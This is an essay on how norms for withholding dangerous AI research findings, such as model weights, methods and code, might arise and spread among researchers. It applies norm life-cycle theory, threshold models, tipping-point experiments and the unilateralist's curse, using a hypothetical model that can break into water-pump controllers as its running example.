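# How publication norms about dangerous AI capabilities might spread among researchers

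## What publication norms are and what they would withhold

A publication norm is a shared expectation among researchers about what they release, to whom, when and in how much detail. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers usually expect one another to publish. Their papers are mostly free to read online, and many come with the code, the data or the trained model. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have argued for exceptions, because a paper or model that helps colleagues may also help someone commit fraud or break into computers. The argument became widely known in February 2019, when the company OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 immediately.

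Withholding here means keeping back all or part of a finding, method, dataset or model because of the harm it could do. The hardest cases involve capability findings, which show that an AI system can do something or how to give it that ability.

### Norms, laws, secrets and habits

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity." Norms differ from other rules in their "oughtness," meaning that members of the group think they should behave this way and think less of members who don't. Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence such as disapproval and excuses. For example, the United States explained at some length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do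 without an emerging norm against mines. By the same test, AI still has a norm of openness, since OpenAI had to give reasons for withholding work in 2019, while laboratories that released everything did not have to explain themselves.

A rule becomes a norm only when those it is meant to govern accept it. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of commercial cyber espionage, which the US government condemned for some time to little effect. A norm began to take shape only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. Likewise, a laboratory's release policy is only a proposal until other laboratories accept that it applies to them. A norm also has to specify who should do what. "Information ought to be free" does not, so in Finnemore's terms it is a principle.

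A law can impose secrecy on people who see no point in it. In the United States the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of patent applications that bear on national security. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites both acts and proposes that high-risk AI researchers submit their results to an authority before publication. Laws and norms often support each other, but not always. Copyright lawyers, for example, have spent years fighting people who see nothing wrong with sharing files.

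Company secrets are harder to distinguish from withholding for safety, because the two look identical from the outside. A firm that withholds a training method because it is dangerous needs its competitors to withhold it too, while a firm protecting its profits would welcome a competitor publishing its own method. A firm can also have both motives. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recalls that OpenAI promised at its founding in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish code. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever later said it would become obvious that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise." Other observers noted that OpenAI became more secretive just as the models became commercially valuable.

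*Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild*, distinguishes social norms from customs. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is a custom, because people do it whatever their neighbors do. People follow a social norm if they expect others to follow it and also expect others to think they ought to. If five laboratories all keep their models private, each for its own commercial reasons, they are following a custom. The other four would have no grounds for complaint if one of them found it profitable to publish.

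### Why openness is the default

Any norm of withholding conflicts with a much older norm of sharing scientific findings. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described findings as common property. The discoverer's only claim on them is recognition, which depends on publication. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," he wrote. His example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself and gained nothing by it. Aldous Huxley still found such a man "selfish and anti-social." This is a problem for anyone who wants researchers to withhold findings from good motives, because on Merton's account scientists condemn suppressing a discovery even when it serves no ulterior purpose.

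Machine learning inherited the norm of openness and in some ways strengthened it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point to the backlash when the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* put its papers behind a paywall, and to leading conferences that demand code and data. But they also observe that few laboratories always publish a fully runnable system, often for practical or commercial reasons. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers eleven years of papers from five top conferences, found that 27% of them use open datasets but share no code.

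Openness lets other people check the work. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to "the exacting scrutiny of fellow experts" and saw no evidence that scientists are unusually honest. Researchers also earn credit by publishing. The Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder organization that ran a project on publication norms, imagines a talented young researcher who picks an employer with no risk review because being able to publish everything is better for a career.

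People outside the rich laboratories also benefit from openness. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on its platform in 2024, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, though they concede that direct evidence of the economic benefit is thin. Openness also lets outsiders examine the laboratories. When only the developer can study a model, the public has to take the developer's word for how dangerous it is. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that firms may look more transparent than they are by publishing code and weights but withholding the training data or the evaluation pipelines.

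Written guidance has begun to allow for some caution. The checklist of ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for research on language technology, mentions "gated release of models" among the ways to reduce a project's risks. The *Main Track Handbook* of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sets out what the conference expects of authors on the societal impact of their research. Such guidance is still far from a norm so widely shared that researchers would be shocked to see a colleague post a dangerous model online.

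### What a team could keep back

A university team might train a modest language model on records of software repairs and find, to its surprise, that the model can break into the controllers that run city water pumps. Nobody had shown that such a cheap model could do this. The team could release six things, each of which would help a different kind of misuser.

| What the team could release | What a misuser gains | Can the team take it back? |
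|---|---|---|
| The fact that it is possible | A reason to try, and confidence that trying will pay off | No |
| The method | A route that saves an expert much trial and error | No |
| The code | The method in working form, for people with less skill | Not once others have copies |
| The training data | Material for building a similar model | Not once others have copies |
| The weights | The finished capability, with no training to pay for | Not once others have copies |
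| Access to the running model | Use of the capability within limits that the team sets | Mostly: the team can close accounts, though users keep what they already obtained |

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, explains why even the first row can be harmful. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just a general idea. For example, knowing that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Drawing attention to an idea already in print can also make it more dangerous, because it shows an adversary which of countless ways of doing harm to explore.

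*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) connects such hazards to the people who would exploit them. Ready-made software helps people with little skill or only a weak motive. Models, code and detailed data help those who have some technical ability but no good researchers. Attention helps those who had not realized that the technology could serve them. The remedies can conflict. If the water-pump team stays quiet, it gives criminals no ideas but may also leave the pump manufacturers with no reason to hurry.

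The form a capability takes can matter a great deal, even after the idea is public. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that fairly good synthetic faces had been possible for well over a year before websites let anyone generate one with a click, which was convenient for people making fake accounts. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions on video, went three years without becoming an easily usable product, and its developers had not shared their code. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the movement toward easier use an "access ratchet" because it generally goes only one way.

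Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. Releasing them gives away more in one irreversible step than publishing anything else about the model. Özcan and colleagues describe how users can cheaply retrain an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to get around its safeguards, and how well-meaning users sometimes weaken those safeguards by accident. License terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although their license explicitly forbade it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks spread irreversibly after release.

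Methods pose a different difficulty, because a laboratory can lock up a file of model weights, but researchers who change jobs take their insights with them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists securing weights and securing algorithmic insights as separate tasks. Some methods are also more sensitive than others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as a common interest, but says that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share." The water-pump team may therefore be able to publish the exam its model passed but not the training method.

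### Between full release and silence

Ovadya and Whittlestone sort the release options by content, timing and distribution. The content options are the items in the table, which a team can release in more or less complete versions. The team can set a release date in advance or wait for an event, such as another group publishing similar work. It can also reassess every few months, or use staged release, putting out weaker versions first and stronger ones later if no serious misuse appears. Distribution can range from the general public to applicants whom the team approves one by one.

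In their companion paper, Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that a field needs answers to at least five questions:

1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Under what circumstances should researchers use each one?
3. What process should govern the decision?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage and pay for all this?

Most public argument has stayed on the first two. A single team can answer those for itself, but the other three call for institutions.

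The water-pump team might answer as follows. It tells the controller manufacturers today, and in three months it publishes a paper that reports the model's success rate but leaves out the training recipe. It releases the scoring code but not the training code. It keeps the dataset and the weights on its own machines, and security staff at water utilities can apply to use the model through a monitored service. The team reviews the arrangement after a year, or sooner if another group publishes. Another team could reasonably decide half of these points differently, and neither team's plan could be described as simply publishing or not publishing.

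The decisions also interfere with one another. Reviewers cannot check a result without its recipe, so the team may have to let them test the running model. The Partnership on AI describes a conference that rejects a paper because the conference requires public data, and a student who reconstructs an entire system from the parts its makers had thought safe to publish. To protect the team's claim to credit, it suggests posting a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of the paper that the team could later use to prove it had the result first.

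*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee decide what to restrict and that its members sign their names to each restriction. They would state who could misuse the work and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether editing or controlled access could reduce it, what level of disclosure they chose, and when they will reconsider. Others could appeal. This would make it harder to protect a trade secret while claiming to serve the public, a practice the Partnership on AI lists among the ways publication norms could go wrong.

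### The case for withholding and the case against

The basic argument for withholding is that a team can later publish what it keeps back now, but cannot take back what it has published. Delay gives defenders time to prepare, and even an imperfect barrier reduces the number of people able to do harm. The Partnership on AI claims only that alternative forms of release make misuse harder and delay it, often without preventing it permanently.

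Critics answer that withholding a result does a lot of harm and achieves little, because someone else will soon find the same thing. They say it concentrates control over AI in a few wealthy groups and can alarm the public by making an advance seem more threatening than it is. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression may even draw attention to the secret, as when the British government's attempt to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* turned a rather dull book into a bestseller.

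A more precise objection is that withholding may delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory that restricts an AI model while other people look for substitutes through theft, independent development or a rival's release. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are assumed, not measured. They are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), which is also the fraction of the capability's value that an open release would add for that group at that date. After one year, this is roughly 39% for the sophisticated attackers and 50% for the defenders, so in the model restriction has delayed the defenders more.

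But an opportunist who can neither steal a model nor build one gains almost the full 100% from an open release. Commey therefore finds that each of the four release policies in the model is best under some assumptions. Keeping the weights private may do a lot of good if the water-pump team is worried about bored teenagers and small-time extortionists, but little if it is mainly worried about a foreign intelligence service.

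People who agree about all of this can still disagree about timing. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that people who expect far more dangerous systems soon have reason to build norms and procedures before they are needed, while others will see only the drawbacks.

The water-pump team can decide only for its own laboratory. Some groups may agree to hold back while others publish and gain an edge, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "defector problem". If a rival posted the weights of a similar model the following week, the team's arrangement would achieve very little, and at present the rival could expect more thanks than blame. What would lead researchers in competing laboratories, companies and countries to expect one another to hold back?

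## How a norm emerges, spreads and becomes taken for granted

Political scientists have asked much the same question about governments, which compete, distrust one another and have no authority above them. The best-known answer is the "life cycle" of norms that Finnemore and Sikkink set out in 1998. First, norm entrepreneurs (people or organizations that campaign for a new norm) persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough governments do so, the norm passes a tipping point and a norm cascade follows, in which the rest adopt it quickly, mainly under pressure from those that already have. In the final stage, internalization, people follow the norm without debating it. Many norms never reach the tipping point.

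### Persuasion

A Swiss banker named Henry Dunant came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 determined to protect the wounded. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigned for a treaty, the first Geneva Convention. Commanders were used to treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain norm entrepreneurs like Dunant without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. They also find that these people plan carefully how to change what others want.

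Support for a new norm depends heavily on what its advocates call the problem. Opponents of "female circumcision" won little support under that name, because many societies value male circumcision. They gained supporters once they called the practice mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. A new norm also has to compete with older ones, and its supporters may have to break them. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences, broke the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes. A machine-learning researcher who refuses on principle to share code also breaks an older norm, though the offense is much milder.

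Norm entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from, and the organization affects which norms they can promote. Some create one for the purpose, as Dunant did. Others work inside an existing institution with other goals, such as the World Bank. Many of the economists there resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits, and so could not justify the projects as good economics. An AI company would presumably find it easier to promote a norm against giving models away than one against selling access to them.

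A norm usually has to be written into rules before it can spread quickly. Rules settle what counts as a violation and how others should respond. After the Gulf War, for example, the existing rules on biological and chemical weapons helped governments coordinate sanctions and inspections against Iraq. But women's suffrage spread without this step. Governments in the Americas set up the first intergovernmental agency for women's issues in 1928, and suffrage then spread in much the same way in regions without one.

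### The tipping point

Women's suffrage is Finnemore and Sikkink's main evidence for a tipping point. Twenty countries gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, while afterward countries did so without any domestic pressure. This change is more convincing evidence than the faster adoption, which could have had many causes unrelated to a norm.

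The campaign against anti-personnel land mines moved much faster. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 did by December. Finnemore and Sikkink write that these 124 had ratified the treaty, but December 1997 was when countries met in Ottawa to sign it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed on December 3 and 4.

Twenty states in 1930 and sixty in 1997 were each roughly a third of the world's total. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore suggest that a norm rarely tips before a third of all states have adopted it. They offer this minimum as a tentative hypothesis. Evidence from two successful campaigns doesn't show how many others reached a third and then stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink also admit that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when one would. Mathematical threshold models offer an explanation, but using them to make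 predictions requires knowing how many others each participant wants to see join first.

A norm's spread also depends on which states adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because they produced mines, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to agree. The land mine norm spread even though the United States, after first supporting a ban, refused to join the treaty.

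A critical actor for a norm of withholding is anyone who could discover and publish what the others are keeping back. One signature from a laboratory that is about to post its model's weights would do more for the norm than a thousand from researchers who have never trained a large model. Moral stature could also matter. Colleagues would probably find it more persuasive if a programmer famous for giving software away held back a model than if a company that sells access to its models did.

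### Peer pressure and habit

Some scholars compare a norm cascade to contagion, but Finnemore and Sikkink think the comparison leaves out how hard early adopters work to get others to follow. Governments that have accepted a norm praise those that follow and censure those that don't, sometimes adding material rewards or sanctions. Private organizations do much of the monitoring. Once states had signed the Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped them teach the new rules to their soldiers, and collected and publicized information about violations.

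Governments give in to this pressure for three main reasons. They want legitimacy, because a government with a reputation as a rogue loses trust abroad, and its own citizens may begin to wonder whether they could have a better one. They also want to show that they belong, and their leaders want others to think well of them and to think well of themselves. The evidence on conformity and esteem comes from psychology. In some experiments, people make statements that are objectively wrong to avoid disagreeing with their group. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that it is hard to generalize from individuals to states.

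The political scientist James Fearon gives social norms the general form "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C." By the tipping point, enough governments have endorsed the norm to change what it means to be a respectable state. The equivalent in AI would be a change in what people mean by a good researcher.

Few people still argue about whether women should vote or whether armies should spare medics. Norms become taken for granted partly through professional training, which teaches people what to value as well as how to do the work. Doctors learn to value life above all else, while soldiers learn to sacrifice it for strategic goals. Habit can also establish norms, but more slowly. People who cooperate on technical tasks for years tend to develop trust, so they sometimes follow a procedure before they believe in it. If an AI conference required every author to answer a routine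 question about misuse, its members might, ten years later, think it obvious to ask.

Finnemore and Sikkink found a possible example of internalization in the journal that published their article. In its first fifty years, *International Organization* carried only one article on gender or women, a review essay. They suspect that a well-internalized norm was the reason. Editors did not have to reject such papers because it did not occur to scholars to write them. If researchers internalized a norm of withholding dangerous results, a review committee might go for years without blocking a paper. But the example is also a warning, because the discipline neglected gender and women without anyone deciding that it should.

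### Looking for excuses

Until a norm reaches that stage, the best sign that it exists is still that people who break it make excuses. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately keep this test separate from whether people comply, because otherwise they could not ask how much a norm affects behavior.

A norm can remain widely accepted and still fail to protect the people it is meant to protect. In August 2013 the Syrian government attacked Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, with chemical weapons and killed at least 734 people. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, cite the political scientist Richard Price on the diplomatic debates that followed. Price concluded that the norm against chemical weapons was robust, because Syria did not reject it and nobody defended the attack as a legitimate exception. Yet there were further chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018.

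If a norm of withholding took hold in AI, laboratories would have to justify releasing powerful model weights rather than withholding them. Not every statement about risk would be evidence of the norm, since a company may describe its model's risks to satisfy a regulator or its own lawyers. A company gives better evidence when it argues to other researchers that its case is an exception, because it then accepts that the rule applies to everyone else.

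### Which norms succeed

Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses about what helps a norm spread, most of which had not been systematically tested when they wrote. A norm of withholding AI findings would be likely to spread according to some of them and unlikely to according to others.

| What helps a norm | Evidence that Finnemore and Sikkink give | How withholding AI findings fares |
|---|---|---|
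| Clear and specific wording | Several scholars argue that ambiguous or complex norms have less effect | Badly if the norm covers "dangerous findings"; better if it covers, say, the weights of any model that can break into a water utility |
| Prominent supporters | Almost all the leaders on women's suffrage were Western states | Well if the best-known laboratories join, although researchers also admire those who give models away |
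| Fit with existing norms | An older prohibition on poison helped sustain the one on chemical weapons | It conflicts with openness but resembles the duty to protect people who take part in experiments |
| Bodily harm to innocent people, with few steps between cause and effect | Campaigns against slavery succeeded, while a temperance campaign by many of the same people failed | Usually badly, because someone has to read the paper, build something and attack somebody before any harm occurs |
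| Adopters who feel insecure about their status | Japan, unsure of its place as an international leader, was more open than Germany to norms about refugees | Unclear, because a new laboratory can earn respect through caution or through a popular open release |
| A crisis that discredits old ideas | Wars and depressions set people looking for new norms | Well after a disaster that investigators trace to a published model |

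The condition about bodily harm is probably the most serious problem for a norm of withholding. Campaigners against land mines had photographs of the victims, but if withholding a dangerous method prevents an attack, there are no victims to photograph. People's sense of who suffers can change, though. Norms against smoking became much more powerful when the public learned that secondhand smoke harms bystanders. Price also doubts that the nature of the harm decides whether a norm takes hold, because he thinks chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that remain legal.

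### Objections to the life cycle

Orchard and Wiener think the model is too tidy. In it, norm entrepreneurs appear only at the beginning, the norm's meaning stays fixed once states have adopted it, and people inside each country no longer play a part. But presidents can also campaign for norms, and courts, legislatures and officials keep reinterpreting them. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025), in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, separate norms from practices and argue that each can change without the other. They replace the single path with four scenarios: norm and practice may stay aligned; practice may drift from the norm by accident; a deliberate change in one may make it diverge from the other; or people may fight openly over what the norm should be.

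AI laboratories could easily endorse a norm without following it, for instance by signing a statement in favor of caution and then releasing the same things as before. Finnemore and Sikkink never claimed that norms must complete the cycle. Their stages are still useful for identifying who is pressuring whom, but not for predicting whether or when a norm will advance.

People may also accept a norm but disagree about what it requires. After a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted the United Nations to deliver aid without the government's consent. He appealed to the "responsibility to protect," a doctrine about preventing atrocities that UN members had endorsed three years earlier. The UN's adviser on the doctrine called this a misapplication. Wiener considers such disputes healthy and has written that "only a contested norm can ever be a good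 norm." In her view, a norm gains legitimacy when the people it affects can help shape it, rather than only object once it is in force. If so, developers of open-weight models would need to help write any norm about weights, and they might well insist on a version that requires them to withhold very little.

The political scientist Amitav Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, objects to the view that norms spread by enlightened outsiders teaching everyone else. He studied the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members have a strong norm against interfering in one another's affairs. In the early 1990s ASEAN adopted a European idea about common security, which the idea's supporters had reworked as "cooperative security," and used it to set up formal security talks and a new regional institution. In the late 1990s it largely rejected a proposal called "flexible engagement,"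 which would have weakened the norm against interference.

Acharya explains the difference by localization, in which local people rebuild a foreign norm to fit their own beliefs. He gives four conditions that favor it:

1. The existing norms are still legitimate but no longer seem adequate to new problems.
2. Credible insiders argue for the change, and nobody sees them as agents of an outside power.
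3. People can attach the new norm to an old one and cut away the parts that don't fit.
4. The borrowing brings wider recognition to some local beliefs.

A campaign for withholding would therefore do better if its advocates presented withholding as an addition to open science. Some of them would also need to come from the open-source community, because the same argument sounds like a sales pitch when a closed competitor makes it. The third condition is the difficult one. ASEAN could trim a norm and still benefit from it, but if one country's laboratories adopt a norm of withholding without the part about weights, they may lose the part that matters most.

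New norms also face organized opponents. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, calls people who defend the existing norm against a new one "antipreneurs." He argues that they have large advantages when the status quo is entrenched, and that scholars have overlooked them by focusing too much on successful campaigns. His criticism applies to the one-third rule, which rests on two successes. Orchard and Wiener cite his example of Russia, which has resisted the responsibility to protect by trying to stop precedents from accumulating. In AI, openness is the entrenched norm, so its defenders have the easier task. They only need each act of withholding to look like an exception that others don't have to follow, and they can achieve that without persuading anyone that dangerous findings are safe to publish.

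Those who oppose a norm may still follow it. Bloomfield notes that the United States, China, Russia and India opposed the land-mine treaty and never signed it, but came to largely follow the norm, especially by not selling mines.

### When an established norm weakens

Norms can decline even after internalization, the last stage of the life cycle. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six case studies to work out when this happens. If a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its setting is. People can't reinterpret a precise norm, so it dies in a changing setting, whereas a vague norm in a stable setting survives in a narrower form. AI technology changes every few months, so clear wording, which helps a norm spread, may also make it more likely to die. For example, a rule against publishing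 the weights of models above a certain size would become absurd once small models could do the same things.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reply that such claims are mostly premature. They reexamined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying, which were the norms against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare and the norm of formally declaring war. In each case they found that the norm had become obsolete, changed or been replaced by another. They argue that norms belong to larger structures of rules and can recover even from a great deal of noncompliance. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, argues that violations can even help a norm develop, because international institutions have to decide how to respond to them.

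The ban on land mines, a major success of 1997, is weakening. According to Global Rift, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty, most recently Poland in February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty during its war with Russia, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. That total includes victims of other explosives left behind by war, so it only roughly indicates how many mines armies are laying. Percy and Sandholtz could point out that Ukraine still feels it needs a legal excuse. Even so, the norm held best in countries that did not expect to need mines, and several of Russia's neighbors abandoned it when they felt threatened. An AI laboratory might likewise abandon a publication norm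 if it thought a competitor was about to overtake it.

A norm's ability to recover from violations is less useful when the norm is to withhold dangerous work than it is for most other norms. A country that lays mines can stop, clear the fields and rejoin the treaty. If a laboratory posts the weights of a dangerous model and then apologizes, the norm may recover, but people who downloaded the weights will still have them.

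### Researchers and firms in place of states

There are fewer than 200 states, and they seldom appear or disappear. There are far more AI researchers, and they change employers, enter the field and leave it. It isn't clear which group the one-third threshold should apply to. One could count everyone who publishes on machine learning, the few groups able to train the strongest models, or the researchers who publish on one risky technique. Each count would put the tipping point in a different place, and Finnemore and Sikkink's cases give no reason to prefer one of them.

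In other ways the theory may fit researchers better than it fits governments. The experiments on conformity and esteem involved individuals. Researchers also share a profession, in which newcomers learn from supervisors, reviewers and prizes what their colleagues respect. But AI researchers, unlike doctors, don't need a license that they can lose. They need only a computer and something to run on it. Withholding is also hard to admire, because colleagues can't see that somebody chose not to write a paper, whereas a government that joins a treaty is seen doing so at a signing ceremony.

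Most of the researchers who could find the most dangerous capabilities work for companies, and their own beliefs may not determine whether a publication norm takes hold. *Handling Resistance to Change When Societal and Workplace Logics Conflict* (Malhotra, Zietsma and colleagues, 2021) found that employees of elite law firms may resist a change they personally value when it conflicts with the established ways of their workplace. Similarly, even if a survey showed that most AI researchers favor caution, the same people might object when a review delays their own paper past a conference deadline.

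Supporters of a change can organize and still fail. Kellogg (2012), in *Making the Cut*, compared two hospitals where reformers tried to change how surgeons worked. Reform succeeded at the hospital she calls Advent and failed at the one she calls Calhoun, although slightly more reformers had mobilized at Calhoun. The reformers differed in rank, and defenders of the old ways used those differences to divide them. AI laboratories have similar differences in rank. A junior safety researcher and a senior engineer may both want to hold back a model, but the engineer has more standing to lose by saying so.

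Finnemore and Sikkink assume that norm entrepreneurs usually need state support, but they mention an exception in which environmental activists pressured McDonald's directly over its clamshell sandwich containers. Customers, investors and employees can shame a company without a treaty. Companies can also campaign for norms themselves. *Sustainability Comes First* (Sendlhofer, 2025) describes an established firm that tried to lead others toward a norm of putting social and environmental goals ahead of economic ones, and OpenAI tried something comparable with GPT-2 in 2019. But a company's motives are easier to doubt than those of Dunant, who had no competitors to hold back. An AI company that urges everyone to publish less may gain if its competitors listen.

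The theory's claim that a norm can spread despite holdouts is the hardest part to apply to AI research. The land-mine norm could spread without the United States because each country that gave up its mines made some fields safer, whatever the others did. But withholding a dangerous finding protects nobody once another group has published it. Every group capable of making the discovery may therefore be a critical actor, and the norm could still fail completely even if nine out of ten of them accept it.

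## Why one researcher who publishes can undo the norm

A group can fail to adopt a norm that most of its members would accept. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as his main example. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before that person will. Someone who would riot alone has a threshold of zero. Granovetter thought the model applied equally to strikes, birth control in Korean villages and walking out of a boring lecture. It also fits a laboratory that would withhold dangerous results if enough of its rivals did.

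### A crowd of one hundred

Imagine 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

Suppose someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else in the square is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagines the newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

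Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people end up rioting when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is just above that value. The average is the same in both crowds, so a survey showing that AI researchers are on average fairly willing to withhold dangerous work would be a poor guide to whether they will withhold it.

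It also matters who has already joined. Suppose people give a friend's behavior twice the weight of a stranger's. Someone with a threshold of 50% stays out if 48 out of 100 people are rioting and all 100 are strangers. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, and 15 of those friends are among the 48 rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

Granovetter assumes that people can see how many others have joined, as they easily can in a riot, but it is hard for a laboratory to tell how many others are withholding papers. A laboratory that would withhold its own if three rivals did the same might never learn that three already are. Public commitments would help if other laboratories believed them.

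### A quarter of the players

Thresholds are hard to measure, but experiments can test whether a determined minority can tip a group. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices, but every group soon settled on one name.

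The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In five of the groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and by the last round only 6% of the other players on average were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other players adopted the new name in every group. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

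Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Their subjects had no attachment to the old name, whereas people often care about established ways of doing things. When they gave the simulated players in their mathematical model a bias toward the old convention, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but real people might behave differently.

The experiment also leaves out the sacrifice that makes withholding difficult. Once most players have switched names, anyone who sticks to the old one loses money in almost every round, whereas a laboratory that publishes a result most others are withholding gets the credit for the discovery. The players also had no reason to think either name was morally better, so they adopted a convention but not a norm.

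The new name could also succeed without everyone adopting it. In the successful groups with the smallest minorities, between 72% and 100% of players took it up. Suppose that five of the world's twenty leading laboratories committed to withholding a certain kind of result and persuaded 72% of the other fifteen to join them. About eleven would join, leaving four outside. This would be a successful change of convention, but any of those four could still publish the result.

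### The last holdouts

If nineteen laboratories withhold a method and the twentieth posts it online, the nineteen have protected nobody and have given up the credit for the discovery. Each laboratory can foresee this, so each has a reason to publish first unless it trusts all the others. Women's suffrage did not depend on every country taking part. Each country that adopted it enfranchised its own citizens, so it would have done some good even if only a third of countries had adopted it.

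Such a norm can fail even when all the researchers want only the common good, because the one most optimistic about publishing can decide for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine well-meaning scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

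Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, publishing has a true value, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each of N groups estimates that value with a random error and publishes if its estimate is positive. If each group has probability p of mistaking a harmful publication for a beneficial one, at least one group does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each group has about a 16% chance of making this mistake. With four groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%.

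The same formula applies whatever a group's reason for publishing. If each of 20 groups independently has a 5% chance of publishing a result, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so the norm will probably fail even though each group is 95% likely to follow it. For the overall chance to fall to 10%, each group's chance would have to be about 0.5%.

The weakest assumption here is that the groups decide independently. Researchers read the same papers and often ask the same colleagues for advice, so they tend to reach similar judgments. This lowers the chance that somebody publishes. If all 20 groups always made the same decision, the chance would be only 5%, but if one group published, all 20 would.

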